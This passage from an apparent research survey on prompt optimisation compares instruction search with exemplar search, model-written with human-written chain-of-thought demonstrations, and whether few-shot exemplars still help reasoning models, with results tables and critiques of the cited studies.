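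Experiments on newer models have not repeated the full grid, and their results are mixed. Removing exemplars from CAPO's search with Llama 3.3 70B lowered accuracy on school mathematics but not on news topics. With GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B, GEPA's instruction search beat MIPROv2's search over both parts. Agrawal and colleagues present this as a reversal of the earlier trend in favour of exemplars, but they did not test GEPA with part of its budget used on exemplars, as the split-budget experiment did for APE and ProTeGi.

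*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also ran both kinds of search, with GPT-4o as the optimiser model, but did not match their costs. It searched for instructions alone with TextGrad, which used at most 15 training examples in each of eight passes. It searched for instructions and exemplars together with a light version of MIPRO, which could use up to 200 training and 300 validation examples. A difference between their scores could therefore come from the search method or the amount of data rather than the exemplars.

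Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, gave each of six optimisers 250 calls to the target model, far fewer than the roughly 1,600 in the 2024 study (32 evaluations on 50 questions). They tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, on seven benchmarks. The table gives average scores in percent for four of the optimisers.

| Optimiser | Average score | Share of runs that changed the starting prompt |
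|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | none |
| GEPA | 59.9 | 14% |
| MIPROv2 | 61.0 | 100% |
| OPRO | 61.5 | 76% |
| BudgetAPO | 63.5 | 87% |

GEPA usually ran out of calls before it could select a better prompt, so it returned the one it started with. Liu and colleagues' method, BudgetAPO, first uses 16 calls to measure how much scores vary from question to question. It then picks a fixed set of 10 to 30 questions, compares every new prompt with the current best on that set, and rewrites the prompt in response to three failures at a time.

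MIPROv2 can search both parts, but its finished prompts in this test had a median length of 39 words. Unless that count covers only the instruction, the prompts were too short to hold several worked exemplars, so MIPROv2's score is weak evidence about joint search. The experiment does show how a small budget limits the search. If each evaluation used 50 questions, 250 calls would allow five evaluations, too few to divide usefully between instructions and exemplars. Using ten questions each would allow 25 evaluations, but on the noisiest benchmark each score would have a standard error of about 15 points, several times the gain that Wan and colleagues found from splitting the budget.

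## Whether human-written reasoning demonstrations are needed

An exemplar for a reasoning task usually needs a chain of thought as well as an answer, but many labelled datasets contain only answers. Some instruction searches use human-written reasoning demonstrations, which stay fixed while the instruction changes. Searches that also change the exemplars, such as PromptBreeder and CAPO, can use the target model's own reasoning instead. People then don't have to write demonstrations, but this approach requires answers that a program can check, extra model calls, and a model that solves at least some of the questions unaided.

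Automating demonstrations saves little work on a single task, because hand-written prompts typically contain only three to eight of them. A stronger reason to automate is that the quality of hand-written demonstrations varies with the writer. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a symbolic reasoning task on which accuracy differed by up to 28.2 points depending on who wrote the demonstrations.

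### What people have to supply

People can contribute final labels, written reasoning, or a description of the task (including any starting instruction). The table lists which of these the main methods need, and includes two methods not yet discussed. Auto-CoT, by Zhang and colleagues, generates reasoning for unlabelled questions. BRIDGE, from *From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), alternates between selecting exemplars and rewriting their reasoning.

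| Method | Final labels | Written reasoning | Description or starting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written demonstrations | Only for the exemplars | Yes | Optional |
| Auto-CoT | No | No | No |
| APE, MoP | Yes | No | No |
| OPRO, SEE | Yes | No | Optional |
| ProTeGi, PromptAgent, EvoPrompt, GEPA | Yes | No | Starting instruction |
| EASE | Yes | No | Optional list of candidate instructions |
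| DSPy's random search, MIPRO | Yes | No | Program with a brief instruction for each module |
| PromptBreeder | Yes | No | Short description |
| CAPO | Yes | No | Description and starting instructions |
| BRIDGE | Yes | None on some tasks, four demonstrations on others | Prompt template |

An instruction search does not need written reasoning, but a developer may still want fixed reasoning exemplars in the prompt. If the developer has already collected labels for scoring, the model can produce these exemplars with little extra work, since the labels show which of its answers are correct. A developer with no labels may find it quicker to write three demonstrations than to label 50 questions.

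### Auto-CoT: reasoning without labels

Auto-CoT needs only a set of questions and a model:

1. Group the questions by meaning, with one cluster for each exemplar.
2. Starting with the question nearest the centre of each cluster, have the model solve it after the words "Let's think step by step".
3. Accept the first question of at most 60 tokens whose solution has at most five steps.
4. Put the accepted questions and solutions in the prompt.

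With the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002, Auto-CoT averaged 71.7% on ten reasoning datasets, compared with 70.6% for hand-written demonstrations and 63.8% for "Let's think step by step" without exemplars. It beat the hand-written demonstrations on nine datasets and tied on the other. However, Auto-CoT made new exemplars for every dataset, while five of the six arithmetic datasets shared one set of hand-written demonstrations, so part of its small lead may come from a better fit to the task. With OpenAI's Codex, Auto-CoT beat the hand-written demonstrations on two of three datasets and did worse on the third.

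On two commonsense datasets, exemplars without reasoning did better than both Auto-CoT and hand-written reasoning. They scored 79.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 74.4% for Auto-CoT and 73.5% for hand-written reasoning, and led by half a point on StrategyQA.

Auto-CoT has no labels to check its solutions against, so its exemplars can contain errors. GPT-3 got 128 of the 600 questions in one arithmetic dataset wrong without exemplars. If errors were independent, only about 15% of random sets of eight solutions would be free of them. However, they cluster, because the model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions. In one case, two exemplars gave the time a chef needed to cook all the potatoes when the question asked only about the remaining ones, and the model then made the same mistake on a third question about a chef. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3 the most similar questions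 as exemplars, it still failed on 46.9% of the 128 questions, compared with 25.8% when the exemplars were random.

Taking one question from each cluster limits the number of exemplars that share a mistake. If all errors fell in one of eight clusters, seven of the eight exemplars, or 87.5%, would be certain to be correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that the chance of all eight being correct would be above 87.5%, but that chance depends on the error rate in the remaining cluster. In the worst cluster they found, the model got 52.3% of questions wrong. However, Auto-CoT's accuracy fell little even when half of its exemplars had wrong answers.

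*Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) modifies Auto-CoT by repeatedly rewriting each exemplar's reasoning while the other exemplars are in the prompt. This can make the solutions more consistent, but the method still does not check them against known answers.

### Filtering by the final answer

If labels are available, a developer can discard solutions that reach the wrong answer, as DSPy's bootstrapping does. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) applied this filter on a larger scale in "reinforced" in-context learning, which fills long prompts with the model's own correct solutions.

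Wan, Zhou and colleagues compared several sources of reasoning on 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with 75 labelled questions for each. The table gives average test accuracy in percent for two Google models from 2024.

| Exemplars | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, answers only | 74.2 | 67.8 |
| All questions, with the model's reasoning, right or wrong | 74.1 | 70.3 |
| All questions, with reasoning written from the known answer | 78.7 | not reported |
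| Only questions that the model answered correctly, with its reasoning | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BRIDGE after two rounds | 87.1 | 83.8 |

Filtering raised accuracy by 5.5 points with Pro and 10 points with Flash, although it removed about a third of Pro's exemplars. With Pro, unfiltered reasoning was no better than answers alone, a less encouraging result than Auto-CoT's. However, the prompts differ in size, and Auto-CoT also screens for short questions and solutions.

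When the target model fails on a question, CAPO falls back to the bare label, which keeps hard questions in the pool. Leaving out the reasoning sometimes helps. With Pro, bare answers beat filtered reasoning on four of the 16 tasks, by almost ten points on film recommendation. But a model shown bare answers may also leave out the reasoning when it answers, which can hurt accuracy on arithmetic. GPT-3 scored 15.6% on GSM8K with answer-only exemplars and 46.9% when people added the reasoning.

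*GRAD* (Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model to write new exemplars for each query. The training reward uses the target model's log-probabilities, so the method does not work with an API that returns only text. For agents, *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) stores the agent's own runs and selects new exemplars from them for each decision.

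### Direct comparisons of human and model reasoning

Two studies from 2026 compare human and model-written reasoning on the same tasks. *From Observation to Intervention* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares hand-written demonstrations with filtered self-generated ones. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the solutions supplied with a competition mathematics dataset with the target model's own solutions. The table gives F1 for DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, and accuracy in percent for everything else.

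| Study | Target model and task | Human | Model | Filter on the model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 79.0 | 81.9 | Right answers only |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 87.0 | 91.6 | Right answers only |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, DROP | 76.5 | 75.0 | Right answers only |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, DROP | 79.2 | 72.7 | Right answers only |
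| Ye and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, working out dates | 73.2 | 53.6 | Right answers only, from DROP |
| Chung and colleagues | Qwen3 14B, number theory, 128 exemplars | 91.2 | 94.4 | None |
| Chung and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B, geometry, 16 exemplars | 58.4 | 61.1 | Wrong answers only |
| Chung and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, geometry, 16 exemplars | 23.6 | 35.6 | Wrong answers only |

Model-written reasoning did better than human demonstrations on mathematics in every row. The near-tie in the DSPy experiment with GPT-3.5 is much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On DROP, human demonstrations did better with both models.

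The result on dates mainly reflects a poor match between the exemplars and the task. The self-generated exemplars came from DROP, whose passages are largely about historical events, and Llama scored 17 points lower with them than with "Let's think step by step" and no exemplars. A few demonstrations written for the task are therefore better than a large pool from a poorly matched one.

Surprisingly, solutions with wrong answers beat correct human ones. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily follow reasoning in its own style, even when the reasoning is wrong. A difference in format could have a similar effect, because the scoring program must find and match the final answer. In another test, they replaced every solution in the prompt with a copy of the first one but kept the correct final answers. With 16 exemplars, this made no difference to Qwen3 8B and slightly helped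 Qwen3 14B. With 128, it lowered their scores by 1.3 and 2.5 points, respectively. At least on these geometry questions, the benefit of a short list of exemplars did not come from the particular steps in each solution.

Chung and colleagues also claim that stronger models gain less from their own reasoning, but their repeated test on number theory contradicts this. Across four prompt sizes, the gain was 3.0 to 4.5 points for Qwen3 14B and 0.2 to 3.0 for the smaller Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B did better with solutions from the stronger Qwen3 14B than with its own when the prompt contained 16 or 32 exemplars, but worse when it contained 64 or 128.

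### BRIDGE: selecting and rewriting in turn

BRIDGE starts from the filtered solutions and repeats two steps:

1. **Optimise.** Try 32 subsets of the exemplars on the labelled questions. A statistical model predicts which subset to try next, with some preference for small ones.
2. **Generate.** Put the best subset in the prompt and have the target model solve all the labelled questions again. The new correct solutions replace the old pool.

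With Gemini 1.5 Pro, two rounds raised average accuracy from 79.6% to 87.1%. Repeating only the second step, with all the correct solutions in the prompt each time, gave 82.4%, so choosing which solutions to include contributed to the gain. Replacing the statistical model with random search gave 84.8% with the same number of evaluations.

The most striking case is the task of tracking seven swapped objects. Pro scored 62.3% with 58 of its own correct solutions in the prompt, and 100% with one solution that BRIDGE chose from the rewritten pool.

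These gains require many model calls. Two rounds with 75 labelled questions take 2 × 32 × 75 = 4,800 calls for scoring and 225 for writing solutions, whereas simple filtering takes 75. The effect of rewriting also depends on the model. With Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 61.0% after the first rewriting step and from 67.6% to 59.2% after the second, though selection more than made up the loss each time.

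The 16 tasks include no comparison with human reasoning. On BIRD, which tests whether a model can turn questions into database queries, BRIDGE began with a human-written prompt containing an expert procedure and four demonstrations. This prompt scored 60.1%, compared with 57.7% for a plain request. BRIDGE kept the human demonstrations and added the model's own reasoning to them. Adding the first batch of model solutions lowered accuracy to 59.1%, and two rounds of BRIDGE raised it to 62.0%.

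### The cold start

A model can't supply its own exemplars if it almost never succeeds. At a success rate of 5%, one attempt at each of 50 questions yields 2.5 usable exemplars on average and has about an 8% chance of yielding none.

More attempts per question may help, depending on how success rates vary between questions. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, eight attempts at a question would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Running eight attempts on all 50 questions would take 400 calls and yield exemplars for about 17 of them. But attempts at the same question are rarely independent. The same 5% average could come from a model that solves five of the questions half the time and never solves the other 45. Eight attempts would then yield only about five exemplars, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

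Once a few exemplars exist, they can help to produce more. Gemini 1.5 Pro initially solved only 15 of 75 questions about closing brackets. With nine of those solutions in the prompt, it solved 45, and after another round of selection it solved 59. Test accuracy rose from 55.5% to 77.5%. However, the model started with a 20% success rate, and at 5% the first pool of solutions might be too small to select from.

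Another option is to give the model the correct answer and have it write the reasoning that leads to it. This produces an exemplar for every question and, in the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro, did almost as well as filtering on average. But on the bracket task it scored only 24.5%, compared with 55.5% for the 15 filtered solutions. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to explain the solution. In that case, a stronger model can write the first exemplars, as GPT-4o did in two of the MIPRO experiments, or a person can write a few.

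### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A filter that checks only the final answer also accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls these false positives and warns that they may limit methods in which a model learns from its own solutions.

Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 40% + 60% × 0.25 = 55% right, and 15/55, or about 27%, of the accepted solutions come from guesses. A prompt with three exemplars drawn at random from a large pool of these accepted solutions would contain at least one guessed solution about 62% of the time.

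Repeated attempts at each question, the obvious remedy for a cold start, make this problem worse. A model that guesses eight times gets at least one right answer 90% of the time. If the filter keeps one solution with the right answer per question, about 57% of the pool would then come from guesses. Requiring the right answer in both of two attempts would reduce that share to about 9%, although a flawed method that reliably gives the right answer would still pass.

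False positives also occur without multiple-choice options. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) checked the solutions of eight models to 50 problems each. Of the 211 right final answers, 21 (10%) had wrong solutions. Some of the problems were yes-or-no questions, which are easy to guess. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 questions on which another model had reached the right answer only by faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Those rates are high because of how the questions were chosen, but they show that models trained to reason have the same problem.

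It is less clear how much false positives harm prompts. Auto-CoT worked despite many wrong exemplars, and Chung and colleagues got good results from solutions with wrong answers. A search that scores exemplar sets on validation questions can reject a set that misleads the model, whatever the reason. False positives are more dangerous when a method never tests its exemplars, or when people will read them as explanations.

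Ye and colleagues propose a stricter filter, which tests whether the reasoning also works on similar questions:

1. A model translates the solution into a short computer program.
2. The method finds labelled questions with the same logical structure.
3. A model changes the numbers and other details in the program to fit each of these questions, but keeps its steps.
4. The method runs the new programs, and keeps the original exemplar if enough of the answers are right.

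New exemplars that included programs as well as reasoning, and that passed a stricter filter, raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the hardest set of arithmetic questions from 58.1% to 65.3%. Adding programs under the ordinary filter gave 62.1%, so the stricter filter contributed about three of the seven points. On DROP, the new exemplars also outscored human demonstrations, by 4.4 points with Llama 3 8B and 1.4 with Qwen2.5 7B.

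The filter needs many labelled questions with the same structure. When Ye and colleagues tested each of Llama's solutions on eight similar questions instead of three, the number that passed fell from 3,913 to 1,387. A developer with 50 varied questions would probably find too few similar questions, and would do better to read the few exemplars in the final prompt.

### The bias towards easy questions

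Filtering keeps questions the model can already solve, so the exemplars may not cover the kinds it gets wrong. Auto-CoT is designed to favour easy questions, because long questions and solutions more often contain mistakes. People who write demonstrations also tend to choose simple cases.

An experiment by Wan, Zhou and colleagues helps to measure how much this bias reduces accuracy. They restricted BRIDGE to the questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved at the start, about 51 of 75 on average. After two rounds, accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 87.1% for the full version, which could add questions as the model learned to solve them. About four of the 7.5 points that BRIDGE gained over simple filtering therefore depended on the newly solved questions. When they repeated the rewriting without selection, the whole gain depended on these questions.

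When the model solves the labelled questions again, it can copy the answers to any that are among the exemplars, so not every newly solved question is a real success. BRIDGE's preference for small subsets reduces this risk. Leaving each question out of the prompt while rewriting its solution would remove the risk, but the calls would need more careful organisation.

### When human demonstrations are worth writing

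Human-written reasoning is most valuable when it contains something the model would not produce unaided. For example, a tax office may require staff to apply certain tests in a fixed order, but a model could reach the right figure without following that order. A filter that checks only the final figure would accept this reasoning as an exemplar, and the model would then follow it. An instruction can state the required order, but a worked case also shows how much detail each step needs. Human demonstrations are similarly valuable for required formats, unless the scoring program checks the format as well as the answer.

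A few human demonstrations can also serve as seeds from which the model writes the rest. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), human-written explanations led to higher accuracy than model-written ones when the prompt contained one exemplar. But generating explanations automatically made it practical to include five exemplars with explanations, which gave the best results.

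When labels are available, a search can pool human-written demonstrations with the model's own and choose among them by validation score. This is useful because demonstrations differ greatly between human writers, and some correct solutions do not help the model.

Human-written demonstrations are easiest to justify when no program can check the answer, as with advice, long reports or judgements of tone. A filter then has no correct answer to compare with the model's output, and a second model judging that output may make the same mistakes as the first. An expert can provide the check by writing or correcting three demonstrations, at least for the examples that the target model will imitate.

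## Whether exemplars still help models trained to reason

Most of the experiments so far used models that answer directly or after a short chain of thought. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. If exemplars no longer help these models, a joint search can improve only the instruction.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) contains the best-known warning against exemplars. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. The paper reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advises users to describe the problem, state the output format and leave exemplars out. It gives no figures with this claim, and it also reports that R1 scored 92.2 on the reading test DROP with three exemplars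 in the prompt.

The warning could mean any of three things, each with a different consequence for prompt search:

- Exemplars add nothing. A search could then drop them and save tokens.
- Badly chosen exemplars do harm. Searching for good ones would then matter more, not less.
- Long reasoning in exemplars does harm. Exemplars with brief reasoning, or only answers, might still help.

### Good demonstrations that lower accuracy

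The usual exemplars may be too simple for R1, which could explain its results. People wrote many of them for weaker models, and the short solutions in them might hold a reasoning model back. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help* with demonstrations that R1 had written.

The researchers drew the exemplars from a collection of 114,000 questions with worked solutions in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. For each test question, they put the one to three most similar examples in the prompt. They tested three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The tests were AIME 2025 (mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (science).

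Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and it fell further with more demonstrations. On AIME, it fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one demonstration and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and by 4 to 8 with three. AIME has only 30 problems, so a six-point loss is about two problems, but a drop in all five models is hard to attribute to chance. Unfamiliar style is also unlikely to explain the drop in the two models that had learned from R1's reasoning.

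### Copying and failed transfer

To explain the losses, Wang, Liang and colleagues divide the model's work into two stages. If x is the question, D the demonstrations, z the chain of thought and y the answer, then

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Demonstrations can affect both the reasoning and the step from reasoning to answer. In one experiment, the model wrote its reasoning with a demonstration in the prompt, and the experimenters removed the demonstration before the model answered. The model did better than when the demonstration stayed in place but worse than when it had none, so some of the damage was already in the reasoning.

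They propose two mechanisms. The first, "semantic misleading", occurs when a demonstration resembles the question so closely that the model copies steps that do not apply. In their example, both problems use the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration makes two four-digit numbers as close as possible by splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18. The test question asks about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each sum to 18.

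The example is weaker than it looks, because that conclusion is correct. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The digits sum to 36, so the difference must also be even, which leaves only 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits sum to at least 10. The model may have reached the step by copying, but the step did not introduce an error.

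The second mechanism is that the model fails to transfer the demonstration's method to the new question. A demonstration about seating listed every pair of neighbours to turn a rule into explicit forbidden patterns. In the test question, no chosen chair could have both neighbours chosen, so the model should have listed groups of three. Instead, it wrongly assumed that no two neighbouring chairs could be chosen.

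These cases illustrate possible causes but do not show how often each one occurs. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of choosing demonstrations poorly from the effect of their excessive length, because every demonstration was both very similar to the question and written in R1's long style. A search that scored sets of demonstrations on validation questions might have rejected the harmful sets.

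### Turning demonstrations into written insights

Wang, Liang and colleagues then built a method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), that lets the model learn from a demonstration without having it in view while solving the problem:

1. The model compares the demonstration's question with the new one and lists similarities and differences.
2. It reads the demonstration's reasoning and writes down which techniques should carry over.
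3. It solves the new question with these notes, but without the demonstration.

A longer version, I2S+, adds as many as three rounds in which the model suggests corrections to its reasoning, reviews them and applies the best one.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Self-Refine is an older method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without demonstrations. The voting columns show the accuracy of the most common answer from 3 or 32 independent attempts, also without demonstrations.

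| Test and model | Direct answer | Self-Refine | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
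| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

I2S+ beat direct answering in all six rows, by 3.4 to 10 points. It is less clear that the demonstrations caused the gains, since extra computation without them helped about as much. Self-Refine beat plain I2S in four rows, and a vote over 32 answers, which Wang, Liang and colleagues chose as roughly comparable in computation, beat I2S+ in four. I2S beat a vote over three answers every time, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on GPQA. Running the same steps with an irrelevant demonstration or none would be a more direct control.

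GPT-4.1 gained the most, rising from 34% to 48% on AIME. However, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* uses GPT-4.1 as its example of a non-reasoning model, so the extra steps may simply have made it reason for longer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA.

I2S writes new notes for each question, so the developer pays for several long responses each time, whereas GEPA turns examples into written advice once, during the search.

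### Mathematics without exemplars

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that exemplars add nothing for models that have learned a subject well. The study compared prompts on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. Its models, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, follow instructions but have no special training in long reasoning. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

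On GSM8K, prompts without exemplars did best when Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring to take the answer from the box where models were told to put it. Exemplars had seemed to help because common scoring programs took the last number in the response as the answer. Models without exemplars often wrote something else after the box, while exemplars led models to end with "So the answer is", which the programs could handle.

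They also replaced the exemplars' questions and reasoning with "xxx" but kept the closing phrase. Under the original scoring, these exemplars still helped a little. When they masked the phrase too, the benefit disappeared.

With the scoring corrected, they tried seven ways of choosing eight exemplars. For the stronger models, results were mostly equal to or worse than those without exemplars, and the few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points. Adding noise to the exemplars made little difference in most settings, even when it replaced half the words or shuffled all of them, so the models apparently made little use of the exemplars' content.

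In *From Harm to Help*, by contrast, the content of the demonstrations clearly affected the models. Cheng and colleagues also used solutions by R1 as exemplars, up to four at a time. With Qwen2.5 models, these usually worked better than traditional short exemplars but rarely better than no exemplars. Long reasoning in exemplars therefore does not harm every model. It may especially harm models that write their own long reasoning, or the harm may come from choosing demonstrations that are too similar to the question.

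### Where exemplars still help

Exemplars still help weaker models, even in mathematics. In the same study, they clearly raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them. Llama 2 7B is larger than both, so training matters as well as size.

*Direct Behavior Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a small model can gain from a single well-made demonstration. In its method, DeBoP, the model writes several step-by-step plans, applies them to 50 labelled questions and keeps the solutions with the right answer. A tree search then edits these solutions by merging, splitting, adding or removing steps. It scores each version by how accurately and quickly the model answers the 50 questions when that version is the demonstration in the prompt.

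On seven BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Llama 3 8B averaged 79.4% with DeBoP's demonstration, 69.7% with ordinary reasoning demonstrations and 51.9% with exemplars that gave only answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the scores were 66.1%, 58.1% and 49.4%. Two methods in which the model devised its own general strategy averaged only 57% with the 8B model, so a worked example was easier for it to use than a general strategy. The experiment measured the benefit of improving a demonstration, but it had no condition without exemplars and so can't show whether including one helps. The search can also produce worse demonstrations than a good human writer does. On the adjective-order task, the 8B model scored 95% with hand-written demonstrations and 82% with DeBoP's.

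Training to follow instructions seems to reduce the need for exemplars in tasks with images too. In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on nine kinds of task, such as counting objects and understanding spatial relations. They used zero, four or eight exemplars. With exemplars, models trained to follow instructions gained little or got slightly worse, while base models, which lack that training, gained more, in some cases by over ten points. Choosing exemplars similar to the question worked no better than choosing them at random.

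Exemplars are most useful when they contain information that the model cannot get from its training or the instruction. This was true of narrow classification tasks, such as identifying flowers in the MIPRO experiments, and of unfamiliar conventions, such as EASE's switched labels. A reasoning model would also need the prompt to supply such conventions, although a clear instruction could often do so in a sentence.

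### What demonstrations change inside a model

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that exemplars have an effect other than fixing the output format. If they only fixed the format, better instructions and scoring programs could replace them.

In their main task, each position on a hidden grid is labelled with a fruit. The prompt lists the fruits along a random walk between neighbouring positions. It then gives pairs of fruits that illustrate a move, such as two steps to the right, and the model has to make the same move from a new fruit. A full demonstration contains a walk, pairs and answers for another grid with the fruits in different places, so the model cannot copy the answers.

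Demonstrations improved the predictions of three Qwen3 base models on all five kinds of grid. The gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations rose towards 32. The scoring compared only the probabilities of the possible fruits, so a better output format cannot explain the improvement.

The experimenters then trained a probe, a simple predictor that reads a model's internal activations, to tell which fruits were neighbours. The probe worked equally well with and without demonstrations, so the model had built a map of the grid in both cases. But with demonstrations, the map was encoded in a different part of the activations, and erasing it harmed the model's predictions more. Demonstrations therefore seem to help the model use information it has already extracted. Matsutani and colleagues note that this explains only part of the gain, since the model can also learn shortcuts from demonstrations,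 such as eliminating unlikely fruits.

Demonstrations also improved scores on ARC-AGI puzzles, website navigation and the board game Othello. The puzzle result is less impressive than it sounds, because the models solved so few puzzles completely that the experimenters counted correct squares instead. On this measure, copying the input grid unchanged would score 51% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 57% on the second.

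The grid experiments used base models, so they do not show that reasoning models need the same help. A long chain of thought might let a model work out how to use the map without demonstrations. The results still rule out the general claim that exemplars only teach format.

### Harm from short demonstrations

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on a much easier task. The model reads a short commentary on a football shootout and names the winner under altered rules. For example, a team might score by missing the net, or the team with the lowest score might win. A person can solve these problems by counting.

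Without exemplars, both reasoning models tested, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B, answered every question correctly. With three solved questions in the prompt as exemplars, R1's accuracy ranged from 88% to 98% across the seven sets of rules, and Nemotron's from 94% to 100%. R1 lost the most accuracy under the rules that had teams score by missing. The exemplars used the same rules as the test question, so they did not contradict the instruction.

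Albright and colleagues also report that exemplars hurt most of the 12 other models, some by large margins. That comparison is unfair, because they drew the few-shot test questions from the half that models had found harder. The problem matters less for the two reasoning models, which had answered every question correctly in the first condition.

One of the other models, GPT-4.1 mini, gained from exemplars despite the harder questions. It rose from 78% to 98% when the lowest score won, but lost one to six points under the other rules. The same three-exemplar format could help a model with a rule it had misapplied and slightly hurt it on rules it already applied correctly. Albright and colleagues do not know why exemplars hurt performance, but suggest that the models may have been unfamiliar with the question-and-answer layout. If so, a search could try other layouts.

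On the multimodal benchmark, accuracy fell for every model Dogan and colleagues tested when they added explanations to exemplars chosen by similarity. A 7-billion-parameter model had written the explanations, and many of the tasks needed recognition more than step-by-step thought. This resembles PaLM 2's results on sarcasm, where exemplars without reasoning worked best. Even brief reasoning in exemplars can therefore lower accuracy if the task does not call for it.

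Developers who use closed models are less likely to make the mistake of including very long reasoning in exemplars, because the leading APIs hide most of the model's reasoning.

### Smaller gains from instruction search

Removing exemplars would not guarantee that searching for an instruction is worthwhile, because the gains from that search can also shrink in larger models. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, ran EvoPrompt on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. On the sentiment task SST-5, optimisation improved accuracy by 12% for the 7B model, 5.9% for the 72B model and 1.1% for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. These appear to be relative gains, since DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose by 0.6 points, from 56.0% to 56.6%.

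They also tried ProTeGi and BPO, a trained model that rewrites prompts, on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The three methods produced average relative gains of between 0.8% and 2.8% across two classification tasks, one summarisation task and one simplification task. Most of these gains are too small to distinguish from noise, since a score of 56% on 500 test questions has a standard error of 2.2 points. Gemini's starting score on SST-5 also varied from 55.6% to 57.6% between methods, which is more than any of them gained.

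*PRIME* (2026), which tests structured prompts on algorithmic tasks, reports that doubling a model's size added about 7.8 points with a basic prompt but only 3.1 with an optimised one, because smaller models gained more from the better prompt.

Size is probably not the only cause. DeepSeek V3 was also trained differently from Qwen2.5, and EvoPrompt mostly swapped synonyms or slightly reworded these prompts. Replacing "identify" with "determine" does little for a strong model. GEPA and Forge, which add task-specific rules, produced much larger gains with newer models. Zhou, Wu and colleagues did not test exemplars or reasoning models, so their results cannot show whether instructions and exemplars lose their value at different rates.

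### What model developers advise

OpenAI's advice for reasoning models, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, is to try a prompt without examples first and add some if needed. The advice dates from the time of the o-series models. OpenAI's more recent guide *Prompt engineering*, which recommends GPT-5.5 as a default, says that reasoning models and other models may need different prompts.

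Anthropic is more favourable to exemplars. Its *Prompting best practices* calls them "one of the most reliable ways to steer Claude's output format, tone, and structure". It recommends examples that match the real use, cover unusual cases and vary enough that the model doesn't learn unintended patterns. The guide now covers Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. An older page, *multishot prompting*, went further and told developers that "More examples = better performance".

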